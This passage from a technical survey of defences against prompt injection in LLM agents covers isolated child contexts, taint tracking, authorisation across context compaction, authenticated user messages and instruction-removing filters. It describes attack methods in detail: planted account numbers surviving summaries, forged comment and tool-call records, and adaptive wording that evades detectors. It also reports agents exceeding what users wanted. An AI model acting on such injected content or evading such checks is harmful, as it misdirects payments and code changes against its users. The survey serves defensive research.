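so accepting a suspicious answer taints the parent just as reading the page would have. The third way is a return through a closed schema, without free text, which the parent fixes when it creates the branch. In the paper's example, a support agent needs to read a public issue tracker and then update internal databases. Its child reads the page and returns only a ticket number, a severity and a component.

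Passing the schema check does not make the answer trusted. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a hijacked child can still pick a false value that the schema permits, such as a "critical" severity for a trivial complaint. Unless the people who deploy APPA have decided in advance to endorse such answers, the value keeps its suspicious label and the parent gains nothing from the branch. The branch does limit what they have to decide on to a small, definite value.

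In one of the paper's tests, an agent sorts emails, and an attacker wants a message marked as important. The policy lets the agent mark emails only as normal or spam, so the attacker can't succeed even with complete control of the child. This also means that the agent can't mark an email as important when it really is.

### What the APPA experiments measured

Kravchenko and colleagues tested three recent models on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks covering poisoned memory, hijacked decisions and data theft. Bench-Corp has 20 office scenarios, which the researchers designed to exercise APPA's mechanisms. In one, an agent answers a public forum thread about deployment timeouts and then files an internal ticket. If the agent read the thread in its main context, it could no longer file the ticket.

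No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's protection on. Half the runs used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in the data. Utility ranged from 64.2% to 76.7% on AgentThreatBench and from 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp. Without enforcement, the same agent completed 88% to 93% of Bench-Corp tasks, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 38% of runs.

Removing the child branches lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's utility on Bench-Corp from 88.0% to 56.5%, but still no attacks succeeded. So the policies stopped the attacks, and the branches let the agent finish its work afterwards.

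If the 1,320 runs were independent, seeing no successful attacks would put the true success rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But the researchers acknowledge that the runs repeat 44 task designs, and counting only those 44 as the sample raises that limit to nearly 7%. The attack texts were also fixed in advance. The comparison with FIDES is weaker still, because the policies that the researchers wrote for two FIDES configurations left out several of the scenarios' rules, such as exactly who may receive a record. Those configurations completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let attacks through in 26% to 35% of runs.

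The researchers left out AgentDojo partly because GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of its injected instructions in 160 undefended runs, so any defence tested on that model would also show zero successful attacks. AgentDojo tasks also tend to end soon after the agent reads the untrusted text, so no later step tests whether the agent kept its permissions. Both points limit what the AgentSys results can show about current models and longer jobs.

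### Shrinking the taint after the fact

Isolation requires the agent to open the branch before it reads the untrusted text. If the text is already in the context, the harness can check whether a particular answer needed it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem, which is why systems usually give an answer the combined label of everything the model read.

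Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a way to do better. Let x be the prompt, C the set of documents in the context, and y the model's answer. For a less restrictive label L′, let C′ contain only the documents that L′ allows. The method accepts L′ as a candidate if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance and U is the negative of perplexity, a measure that is low when the model gives the answer's words a high probability. In plain terms, the documents in C′ must make the original answer nearly as likely as the full set did. The harness then runs the model again on x and C′ alone, and returns the new answer y′ with the label L′.

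This is sound because the second run produces y′ from a context that never held the excluded documents. If the estimate of influence is wrong, which an attacker can deliberately cause, y′ may be a poor answer, but it won't contain the attacker's words. An agent's earlier outputs also count as documents, so the harness has to exclude any that the agent produced after reading untrusted text.

Skipping the second run and putting the better label on the original answer would be unsafe. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, so one altered detail hardly changes it. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the untrusted document changed one of them to something that the trusted documents make a thousand times less likely. That change raises the answer's perplexity, measured without the untrusted document, by a factor of 1000^(1/200), or about 3.5%. An increase from 1.5 to about 1.55 is well within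 the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent tests. Yet the changed token might be the name of a file to delete, which the second run would almost certainly correct.

A smaller gap remains even with the second run, because the untrusted text helps to determine which documents count as sufficient. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the attacker can influence one bit, which is whether a trusted answer appears at all. With many labels, the attacker can also influence which trusted sources are used. If one trusted analyst is optimistic about a merger and another is pessimistic, a planted document could push the first answer towards optimism, and the search might then find that the optimist's report alone supports it. The regenerated answer would then be based entirely on a trusted report that the attacker had helped to select.

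Siddiqui and colleagues warn that an attacker could also prevent the method from working by adding distracting material until no smaller set of documents reproduces the answer. The label then stays restrictive and the agent stays stuck, so the attack makes the agent less useful but no less safe.

They tested the method with Llama 2 models on 40 conversations in which an agent searched the web, email or a calendar. In 20 of these, the trusted results were enough to answer, and the method improved the label in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 and 16, respectively. But on a larger set of questions about pairs of news articles, only 647 of 3,465 answers could have a better label, and the method found it for at most 57% of those.

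The method fails by design on the bug report, because no trusted document describes the bug. It would succeed if a maintainer reproduced the crash and wrote a note about it, since the agent could then work from the note. Siddiqui and colleagues regard this as a natural form of endorsement, in which a trusted person repeats what an untrusted source said. Its safety depends on what that person repeats, because a maintainer who pastes the stranger's report into the note gives the planted instruction a trusted label.

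### Tracing influence through paraphrase and decisions

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, try to measure influence directly, without regenerating anything. They make tiny random changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model, then calculate how much the probabilities of the next token shift. In their example, a CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of influence to that instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

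They proved, with a computer-checked proof, that their measure is an upper bound in the following sense. If τ is the size of the random changes, U the change and Y the next token, then

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ approaches 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. This covers very small changes around the text that the model actually read. An attacker can replace the whole passage, which the bound doesn't address. A high score is a good reason to inspect a tool call, and the method did find most attacks in the researchers' tests. A low score can't justify calling the context clean.

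Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, show how many routes such a measure would have to cover. Their system, NeuroTaint, looks through the records of finished runs for three kinds of influence:

- A web page asks an agent to include confidential patient details in a memo, reworded in polished language. The details arrive in the memo with none of the page's wording.
- A search result states that all findings must go to an outside address before any other step. The agent then sends its findings to that address instead of running code as it normally would, so the search result has changed which tool it calls.
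- An agent saves a confidential forecast to memory on Monday. On Thursday, in a new session, it retrieves the note and puts the figures in a report.

NeuroTaint checks first for copied text, then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the suspect text. In 400 scenarios, 200 of which contained a real flow, it found 187 of the flows and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened the resemblance.

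That gives an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flows and false alarms) of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The FIDES score is weak evidence about careful labelling, because the baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks and many of its errors were false alarms of the kind that conservative labelling allows by design.

NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it can help an investigator but can't block a call. It would also be risky as a test for removing taint, because it replaces one source at a time. An attacker who planted the same instruction on two pages could make each look unnecessary, since the other would still produce the call. The model that makes the judgment also reads the original history, including the planted text. Regeneration avoids both problems by removing all the untrusted documents together and not relying on any model's judgment of them.

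### What remains after the context is gone

Discarding a context deletes text that the model would otherwise keep reading, but it doesn't undo anything the model did while it had the text. Kravchenko and colleagues state this limit for APPA's branches, and it applies to any worker that can use tools.

Files are the easiest channel to overlook. Suppose a child reads the bug report, saves a script that reproduces the crash in the project folder and returns only "yes". The parent's context stays clean until the parent reads the script. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, stores a label with each file after the command that wrote it ends. When a later command reads the file, the shell adds that label to the command's own, even in a new session. One label covers the whole file, so a hijacked child that adds a line to a shared notes file taints every session that then reads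 it.

Saved memory needs the same treatment. *SPA* attaches the stored label to anything an agent retrieves from an earlier query, and NeuroTaint saves its record of sources alongside each memory. Otherwise, in the next session, the agent would find a note in its own memory with nothing to indicate that untrusted text had shaped it.

Messages and payments can't be recalled. APPA keeps one log of completed actions for the parent and all its children, and abandoning a child doesn't erase its entries. A rule that an announcement may be sent only once therefore still holds after the child that sent it is abandoned. The rule fails if the announcement is sent but the connection drops before the mail service confirms it, because the log then has no record of it and the parent may send it again. Kravchenko and colleagues suggest giving each action a unique key so that the receiving service can reject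 duplicates.

Most of these problems can be avoided if the reader can't make changes that remain after its context is deleted. The program that sorts bug reports with three possible answers gives its reader no tools, so there is nothing to undo. A reader that must run code can work on a copy of the project, which the harness has to delete along with the context. In the type-directed bug fixer, the reader works on one copy and the agent that makes the repair starts from a separate, clean one.

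## Carrying proof of who said what across a summary

An agent can keep working in a context that contains untrusted text if something else decides which actions it may take. A separate model that sees no untrusted text can read the user's request and list the actions that the request justifies. The agent then reads whatever it needs, and an injected instruction fails if it calls for an action that isn't on the list. This works only if the harness can identify which words came from the user. In a long session, the harness may have a model replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, so that work can continue. This step, called compaction, can remove the record of which words came from the user.

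### Deriving permissions from the request

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built an authoriser, a component that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a policy listing which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against the policy and blocks anything it doesn't allow. If the user asks for a summary of unread emails, the policy can allow the agent to read mail but not send it, so a planted instruction to forward the inbox has no effect.

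An agent can't always tell from a request which tool calls it will need. If the user asks it to do the tasks in Alice's email, the first policy can allow only a search for that email. Progent lets a model propose a new policy after each tool result. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve it. A solver compares the two policies, so an injection that fools the model can't widen the policy unnoticed.

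On AgentDojo, the first policy alone lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, and updating the policy lowered it to 1.0%. The runs with updates approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues regard as the worst case. Only 6% of updates were expansions.

For the bug report about accented file names, a policy could let the agent edit the export code but not add an account to the release list. The agent's context would still be tainted, so it could be hijacked into making a harmful edit to that code. Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

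### When a summary takes the request's place

Progent normally writes one initial policy for a whole session, which suits a single task. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, tested Progent on sessions with two tasks. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the policy was frozen at the first request, and in 41 when each request got a new policy. They therefore modified Progent to derive a policy for each request from the latest user message.

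The message that the authoriser reads as the user's request can be a summary the user didn't write. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, insert the summary into the conversation as a user message. Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, which they had set to compact unusually often. In all 1,108, the summary ended up where the authoriser reads the request. The code of eight other harnesses puts it in the same position.

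In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The description of one transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. The harness then compacts the session, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. At the next request, the policy model treats the summary as the user's words and writes a policy that allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

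The researchers tested whether the summary's position was responsible by presenting the same kind of summary as either a user message or a tool result. The summary led to a policy that named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs when it was a user message, but changed none of 28 policies when it was a tool result. When a small model wrote the summaries, attacks that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded afterwards in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 when the agent had no authoriser.

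The same failure can happen without a summary. By default, the agent framework smolagents gives tool output the user role and merges it with neighbouring user messages. When the researchers combined it with Progent, all 16 of the banking policies they tested named the attacker's account.

### The rent example

Fei and colleagues tested whether stating the correct account number keeps a user safe. In their test, the user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what is in a notice. An attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number but contains no instruction to the agent. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

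GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, using the compaction prompts of Claude Code and Codex. When GPT-4o derived the policy from the summary, the policy allowed the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). GPT-5.5's policy allowed it in 189 of the same 320 (59%). Neither model's policy ever allowed it when derived from the user's own words.

The attack worked better on GPT-5.5 when the notice used less persuasive wording. The model admitted the account in 68 of 160 cases when the notice announced a change of account, and in 121 of 160 when the notice just listed an account number in a field.

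The researchers then let an agent act on some of these policies. In 80 runs under policies derived from the summary, it sent the rent to the attacker 33 times.

### What text alone can establish

A policy model that reads only text has to infer from the text who wrote each part. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such system can separate genuine records from forged ones.

Suppose the text includes a notice with an account number. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the system reads when the landlord wrote the notice, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of texts S:

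TV(P_L, P_A) = max |P_L(S) − P_A(S)|.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

Let g(t) be the probability that the system, after reading text t, permits a payment to the account in the notice. Averaging g over genuine texts gives p_L, the share of genuine accounts it admits, and averaging over forged texts gives p_A. Subtracting,

p_L − p_A = Σ [P_L(t) − P_A(t)] g(t) ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

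The sum is largest when g(t) is 1 for every text that is more likely to be genuine than forged and 0 for the rest. The sum then equals the total variation distance, so no tighter bound holds for all systems.

If the distance is 0.1, a system that admits 95% of genuine records must admit at least 85% of forged ones. A system that refuses 95% of forged records can admit at most 15% of genuine ones. Someone shown a single text, with even odds that it is genuine, could correctly guess whether it is genuine at most 55% of the time. A better summary prompt or a more capable policy model can't improve on these limits, because the system still has only the text to work from.

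This explains why injected instructions are easier to flag than injected data. Landlords don't normally write orders to AI assistants, so a notice that contains one looks very different from a genuine notice, and the distance is close to 1. An attacker who writes only an account number in the usual format can bring the distance close to 0.

The summaries in the rent test fit this explanation. An attacker can write a notice that contains an injected instruction or one that contains only data. When the notice contained an instruction, all 159 summaries that kept the account number marked the notice as suspicious, and neither policy model ever admitted the account. When it contained only data, 30 of 319 summaries marked it as suspicious.

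Marking a possible injection in the summary helps, but only partly. When the researchers inserted one sentence into unmarked summaries to flag the attacker's account as a possible injection, the number of policies that named the account fell from 92 of 150 to 58 of 150.

The rent failure was avoidable even under the text-only bound. A system that refuses every account number found in a notice has p_L = p_A = 0, which satisfies the bound, and this would have been the right behaviour for a user who had already supplied the account. The policy model had that information in the summary but treated the rest of the summary as the user's words too. The bound becomes an obstacle when the user relies on the notice for the account number, because the system then has to accept some notices and refuse others.

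### When the summary leaves the account out

A policy can hardly name an account that the policy model has never seen. The retention bound in Fei and colleagues makes this exact. An identifier has h bits of min-entropy if the best single guess at it is right with probability 2^(−h). If the summary reveals nothing more about the identifier, a policy of L characters contains it with probability at most

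L² · 2^(−h).

In the proof, a policy of L characters has at most L² substrings, and each one matches the identifier with probability at most 2^(−h).

| Policy length | Random digits in the account number | Upper bound on naming it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 characters | 8 | 1% |
| 10,000 characters | 8 | 100%, so no limit |
| 10,000 characters | 16 | 1 in 100 million |

The bound is loose for short numbers. An eight-digit number can start at only 993 positions in a 1,000-character policy, so the true probability is at most about 0.001%.

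In the AgentDojo tests, 918 of 1,472 summaries left out the attacker's identifier, and none of the resulting policies named it. Telling the summariser to drop account numbers would not reliably stop the attack, though, because a policy can permit a payment to an account without naming it. A rule that limits only the amount allows a transfer to anyone. Of 410 banking policies derived from summaries without the attacker's account, 78 still permitted the attacker's transfer. In a separate test under stored policies that permitted the attacker's call, the agent found the account by rereading the poisoned item and completed the call in 26 of 80 runs.

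Even with a prompt designed to suppress identifiers, the policy allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking cases. The prompt can also remove the landlord's real account number, which the policy needs in order to restrict the payment.

### Why separate role fields don't solve this

These results seem to conflict with those in *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026), a study of the same step. Dabirsiaghi planted text with a forged user label in material that coding agents read. In harnesses that turn the conversation into one string before summarising it, the summary usually recorded the forgery as the user's own approval. This never happened in the four harnesses, including Codex, that keep each message's role in a separate field. Yet Codex is one of the two products in which Fei and colleagues found the summary in the user's place every time.

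One of the two studies concerns the summariser's input and the other its output. Separate role fields protect the input, because a web page can't change the field that identifies it as tool output. They don't determine where the harness puts the summary. If the harness puts it in a user message, the next reader can no longer use the role fields to distinguish tool output from what the user wrote.

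The studies also count different things as failures. Dabirsiaghi counted a failure only when the summary presented the planted text as coming from the user. Summaries from harnesses with role fields often kept the planted text, but described it as something the agent had read in a document. By Dabirsiaghi's measure, a summary does not fail if it accurately records that the notice gives a certain account for the rent. But a policy model that finds that sentence in a user message may still authorise a payment to the account.

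For the same reason, checking the summary's claims about the user isn't enough. Dabirsiaghi tested software that compares each statement the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the forgeries but also demoted 2% of legitimate statements. Even a perfect version of this check would leave in place an account that the summary correctly attributes to a notice, because that isn't a claim about the user.

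OpenAI's Codex has a reviewer, Guardian, that checks calls with side effects against what the user has authorised. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues rewrote saved summaries to list a payment to the attacker as a pending user request, the older version of Guardian approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases and the newer version in none.

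### The witnessed-request gate

Moving the summary out of the user's position leaves the policy model with only the user's latest message. In the rent example, the user requests a payment in that message but doesn't give the account number, and every policy derived from it alone did not restrict the recipient. The policy model also needs the user's earlier messages.

Fei and colleagues propose a witnessed-request gate, which gives the policy model the user's exact words while the agent continues to read the summary. The gate relies on message authentication codes, which are short tags that software calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check a tag, but making a valid tag for a new message without the key isn't feasible.

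The gate works in three steps:

1. When a user's message arrives, the harness numbers it and creates a tag that covers the session, the number, the source and the exact text.
2. At compaction, ordinary software copies every tagged message unchanged into a list. It checks that the numbers run from 1 to m with no gaps, then creates a second tag for the complete list in order. The summariser can rewrite everything else for the agent.
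3. Before the policy model reads the list, the gate checks all the tags, the order, and that m matches the harness's own count of messages. It also checks that nobody has used this list before.

If any check fails, the harness installs an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

Each check stops a different attack. Without tags on the messages, an attacker could insert a sentence and attribute it to the user. With only those tags, an attacker could still reuse a genuine message. If the user wrote "pay account A" and later "pay account B instead", swapping the two would reverse the decision even though both are authentic. The tag on the ordered list prevents this. The count prevents an attacker from leaving out the last message, which might be a cancellation.

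*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a related design that tags each user message with a timestamp and a single-use number. Every tool call must refer to a recent authenticated message. This stops an attacker from replaying an old message, but checking each message separately can't reveal that a list is missing one.

Fei and colleagues prove that, if nobody can forge the tags and the harness applies them correctly, the policy model receives exactly the user's messages or nothing. If the gate accepts the list, the policy has the same probability distribution as it would without compaction. An attacker can therefore cause a refusal but can't affect what the policy permits. This choice between two outcomes gives the attacker one bit of capacity each time a list goes through the gate.

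The gate keeps only the policy model's context clean. The agent still reads a summary that may contain injected text, and it can still misuse whatever the policy allows.

### How the gate performed

The researchers reran 40 attacked AgentDojo cases. The first column below shows what the policy model read, and the second shows what the agent read.

| Basis of the policy | Agent's material | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
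| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request | Full conversation, no compaction | 1 | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded through the gate while the agent read the summary. If the 40 cases were independent, the true success rate would be below about 7% with 95% confidence. The gate's policies permitted the attacker's call in five or six cases because the user's request hadn't specified the recipient, but the agent didn't complete the call.

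The gate itself barely reduced utility. When the summary was passed as a tool result, the agent completed 19 tasks with the gate and 18 with a policy based on the latest message. It completed 26 when it received only the user's messages, perhaps because it went back to the original sources instead of relying on the summary. Going back to the sources also exposed it to the injected text again, and one attack succeeded.

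Fei and colleagues also tested the gate against eight attacks, using 76 banking conversations for each. Six attacks altered the saved records, for example by replaying, splicing, reordering or deleting messages. The other two controlled which records reached the software that builds the list, either by omitting a later message or by submitting an outdated version. In all 608 trials, the policy model received either the user's exact messages or nothing. A version without the message count accepted the last two attacks every time.

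A simpler filter, which passes on every user message not marked as a summary, gave the policy model the same text as the gate did in the 40 ordinary cases. It failed when the records passed through a file the agent could edit, because a hijacked agent could add old or altered messages. If the harness keeps the user's messages somewhere the agent can't write, it doesn't need the tags.

The gate hasn't been used in a production harness and was tested on replayed sessions. It also doesn't cover policy updates that Progent makes while the agent works. In the rent scenario, before any compaction, Progent's update step read the notice and added a payment to the attacker's account in 8 of 80 runs.

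### What an authentic message can still get wrong

A tag proves where text entered the system, which may not be where it was written. If a maintainer pastes part of a stranger's bug report into a trusted note, the pasted text counts as the maintainer's own words. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found the same limit in a tag-based defence. The defence stopped every attack that lacked a valid tag, but when a legitimate component tagged an attacker's text, the check correctly accepted the tag and let the instructions through.

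Messages between agents raise the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that judges actions from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without receiving tool results or the agent's explanations. Inside a subagent, the parent agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so any task looks as if the user authorised it. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the parent delegates it, while the reviewer's input still shows that an agent chose it.

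Even the user's real words need interpretation. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had exceeded what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not be agreeing to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

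### Values that the user leaves to a document

If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives, no user message contains the account number. The gate tags the same words whether the landlord or an attacker wrote the notice, so the text-only bound still applies. Improving on that bound requires evidence of the notice's source that an attacker can't copy.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, use evidence that ordinary systems already provide, such as a verified email sender. They accept values from three sources:

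- the user's request and account identity;
- an authenticated source that the user named in the request;
- protected records, such as the bank's log of the user's completed payments.

Before the task starts, a model reads only trusted input and chooses which sources may supply each sensitive argument. As the agent works, software labels the origin of everything it reads. When the agent tries to make a payment, the software checks that the account number appears in full in text from an accepted source. If the user asked the agent to follow the landlord's email, the software accepts a number sent from the landlord's verified address but rejects one from an attacker who signs the email with the landlord's name.

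ROPE lets an agent do much of the work that a policy based only on the user's request would block. On AgentDyn, whose tasks often depend on helpful outside text, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and not under attack completed 46.7% of tasks with no defence, 36.7% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. Under attack, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 49.6% of cases with no defence and 0.3% with ROPE.

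A verified sender can still pass on somebody else's text. If the landlord's account forwards an attacker's notice, the number appears in an authenticated email. Fei and colleagues would let a harness tag the output of trusted tools, except for any field that holds text from another author. That works when the tool separates the fields, but a forwarded notice may be in the middle of an ordinary message.

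In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) lets an agent act on a value from an untrusted source only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. Two copies of the same web page don't count as independent sources. Louck designed this rule for notes that an agent saves and reads weeks later, when its own paraphrase may have hidden where the information came from.

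Proof of authorship adds very little for the bug report. GitHub can show which account filed it, but the account belongs to a stranger, and there may be no second source for what the stranger saw. The gate can preserve the maintainer's request to fix the bug, but the description of the crash remains untrusted no matter how carefully the harness records who wrote it.

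## Removing instructions from text that must cross

As the bug-fixing experiments suggested, a sentence of prose about a crash can be much more useful to an agent than a schema. An agent that answers complaints needs prose too, because its reply depends on what the customer wrote. In such cases, a harness can pass the prose through a filter that tries to remove instructions and leave everything else.

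A filter can work on the original text or on a summary of it. The filter's output keeps the label U because a stranger still influenced the wording. No schema limits what gets through, so the evidence for using a filter has to come from measurements.

### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a classifier that scores a passage for injected instructions and blocks it if the score is too high. Most are small language models trained on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known injections. Blocking also discards useful text, because one suspicious sentence removes the whole passage. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector called Sentinel in front of an AgentDojo agent. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 7% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it.

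In CommandSans, by Das and colleagues, a small model marks each token in a tool result that belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI system, and software deletes the marked tokens. The model can only label text, so an attacker may get it to mislabel an instruction but can't get it to follow one. A filter that prompts an ordinary language model to clean the text, like the one in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), doesn't have that protection. Das and colleagues trained their first version on 4,000 harmless samples in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions to AI systems, then added attacks to the training data for a second version.

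Removing only the instructions addressed to machines preserves the steps for reproducing a bug, but it can also let harmful requests through. In one of the paper's training examples, an email asks its recipient to send money to the sender's bank account. The labels don't mark that request for removal because it addresses a person, but an agent that handles the person's email might still act on it. A bug report that asks the maintainers to add an account to the release list could get through in the same way.

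DataFilter uses the user's request to decide what to delete. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to read the request and the untrusted text, then write the text out again without the injection. They made training examples by inserting a task from one sample into the data of another:

- input: the request, and the data with the inserted task;
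- correct output: the data alone.

DataFilter's training data also included untouched samples, so that the model would learn to copy harmless text in full. Early versions invented endings for text they had partly deleted, so the researchers added samples that stop abruptly. Because DataFilter generates its output, a hijacked copy could add new text as well as fail to remove injected instructions.

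*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defense that extracts what the agent needs and discards the rest. Before a tool call, a model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. After the call, a model extracts only the data that fit. If the agent needs a whole email, a second check gives the text to a model and tests whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, the model deletes the part that triggered the call, much as AgentSys cleans a result after its validator rejects a call.

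The figures below come from AgentDojo, with an attack that presents the attacker's request as an important message.

| Filter | Agent's model | Change in tasks completed without an attack, in points | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel | GPT-4o | −62 | 34.7% | 0% |
| CommandSans, second version | GPT-4o | +8 | 34.7% | 3.5% |
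| DataFilter | GPT-4o | within 2 | 42.2% | 0.2% |
| Extraction and second check | qwen3-32b | −38 | 29.8% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and second check | gpt-oss-120b | −13 | 26.5% | 0.5% |

The eight-point gain for CommandSans is eight of 97 tasks, and the same filter lowered the scores of agents on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by four or five points each. Much of the loss with qwen3-32b came from the second check, where the model misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and deleted information the task required. Detectors can also let too many attacks through. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests, Meta's Prompt Guard lowered attack success only from 42.2% to 25.9%.

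### Attackers who adapt to the filter

In all these tests, the attack text stayed the same whatever the filter did, but a real attacker can rewrite a message that fails. Of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, 14 use automated search to find effective wording, but defenders still test mainly against hand-written templates.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including four detectors, against attackers who adapt. The automated attacker proposed a text, received the detector's verdict and confidence score, and revised the text until it worked. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 people, who collectively broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search broke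 69% of the same scenarios.

Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office policy, so a detector that flagged them would also flag a lot of legitimate correspondence. Combining several detectors didn't solve this. Feedback from the detector made successful texts easier to find, but withholding that feedback offers limited protection when the filter is public, as DataFilter is, because an attacker can practise on a private copy.

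None of the 12 defences deletes instructions and passes on the rest. There is less evidence on adaptive attacks against that kind of filter, but it is less discouraging. Das and colleagues invited experts to attack an email agent protected by the first version of CommandSans. The experts had the source code but not the trained model, and they could see which words the filter had deleted. They succeeded in 2.8% of submissions, compared with 34.4% without the filter. Most successful submissions disguised the spelling of an instruction. Only one submission in 360 succeeded by rephrasing the instruction as a compliance rule.

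That rate is per submission, and an attacker can send many. If each attempt independently had a 2.8% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed about half the time. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better, and one who sees no results may do worse. Das and colleagues retrained the filter after the study and report a rate of 1.7% for the new version, but nobody had yet designed attacks against it.

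*MINE* (2026) describes another filter that removes suspicious passages. Its developers used their full knowledge of the filter to write an attack, which succeeded 4.8% of the time on short documents and 23.2% on long ones. The higher rate is discouraging for agents because they often read long documents.

Attackers are also improving. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write injections using only the defended system's replies as feedback, and found leading defences vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models without filters and found that their resistance falls as the attacking model gets stronger. Its adaptive attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with a budget of 25 queries, while a standard attack succeeded in 2.

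One kind of filter worked in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested defences against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary software checked each reply before sending it. A developer protecting secrets knows what the filter must block, but nobody has a list of the false statements that a bug report might contain.

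### Attacks that contain no instruction

Yu and colleagues give an example that their own filter would miss. A user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and the agent looks up the doctor's email address, but an attacker has planted a sentence giving a different one. The extractor looks for an email address, finds the attacker's in the right format and passes it on. The planted sentence contains no command, and the agent makes the kind of call that the user requested.

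*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack in which a stranger's text is disguised as data from a trusted source. For example, an email tool returns a record with a sender field, which the mail service fills in, and a body, which the sender writes. The attacker formats part of the body to look like another record with a different sender. Software that parses the record still treats the forged record as body text, but a language model may read it as real.

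Let M(I, T, X) be the model's output when it reads instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data X, and let a be the attacker's text. An ordinary injection works if the model treats a as an instruction:

M(I, T, X + a) ≈ M(I + a, T, X).

Agent data injection works if the model treats a as trusted data:

M(I, T, X + a) ≈ M(I, T + a, X).

The instructions don't change, so the agent continues with the user's task but uses the attacker's facts. In demonstrations on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Choi and colleagues made a stranger's comment on a bug report appear to come from a maintainer, and the agents ran the commands in it. In another attack, the description of a proposed code change included a forged tool call record showing a harmless change. The agents treated the record as the result of their own review and merged the real, malicious change.

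The researchers measured the attack separately from any agent by asking six models questions such as who had written the first comment. The models returned the attacker's answer 31% to 43% of the time when the data were in JSON, and 33% to 100% of the time when the data described a web page. The forged punctuation didn't have to match the real format. When the researchers replaced quotation marks with dollar signs, the attack still worked on GPT-5.2 39% of the time.

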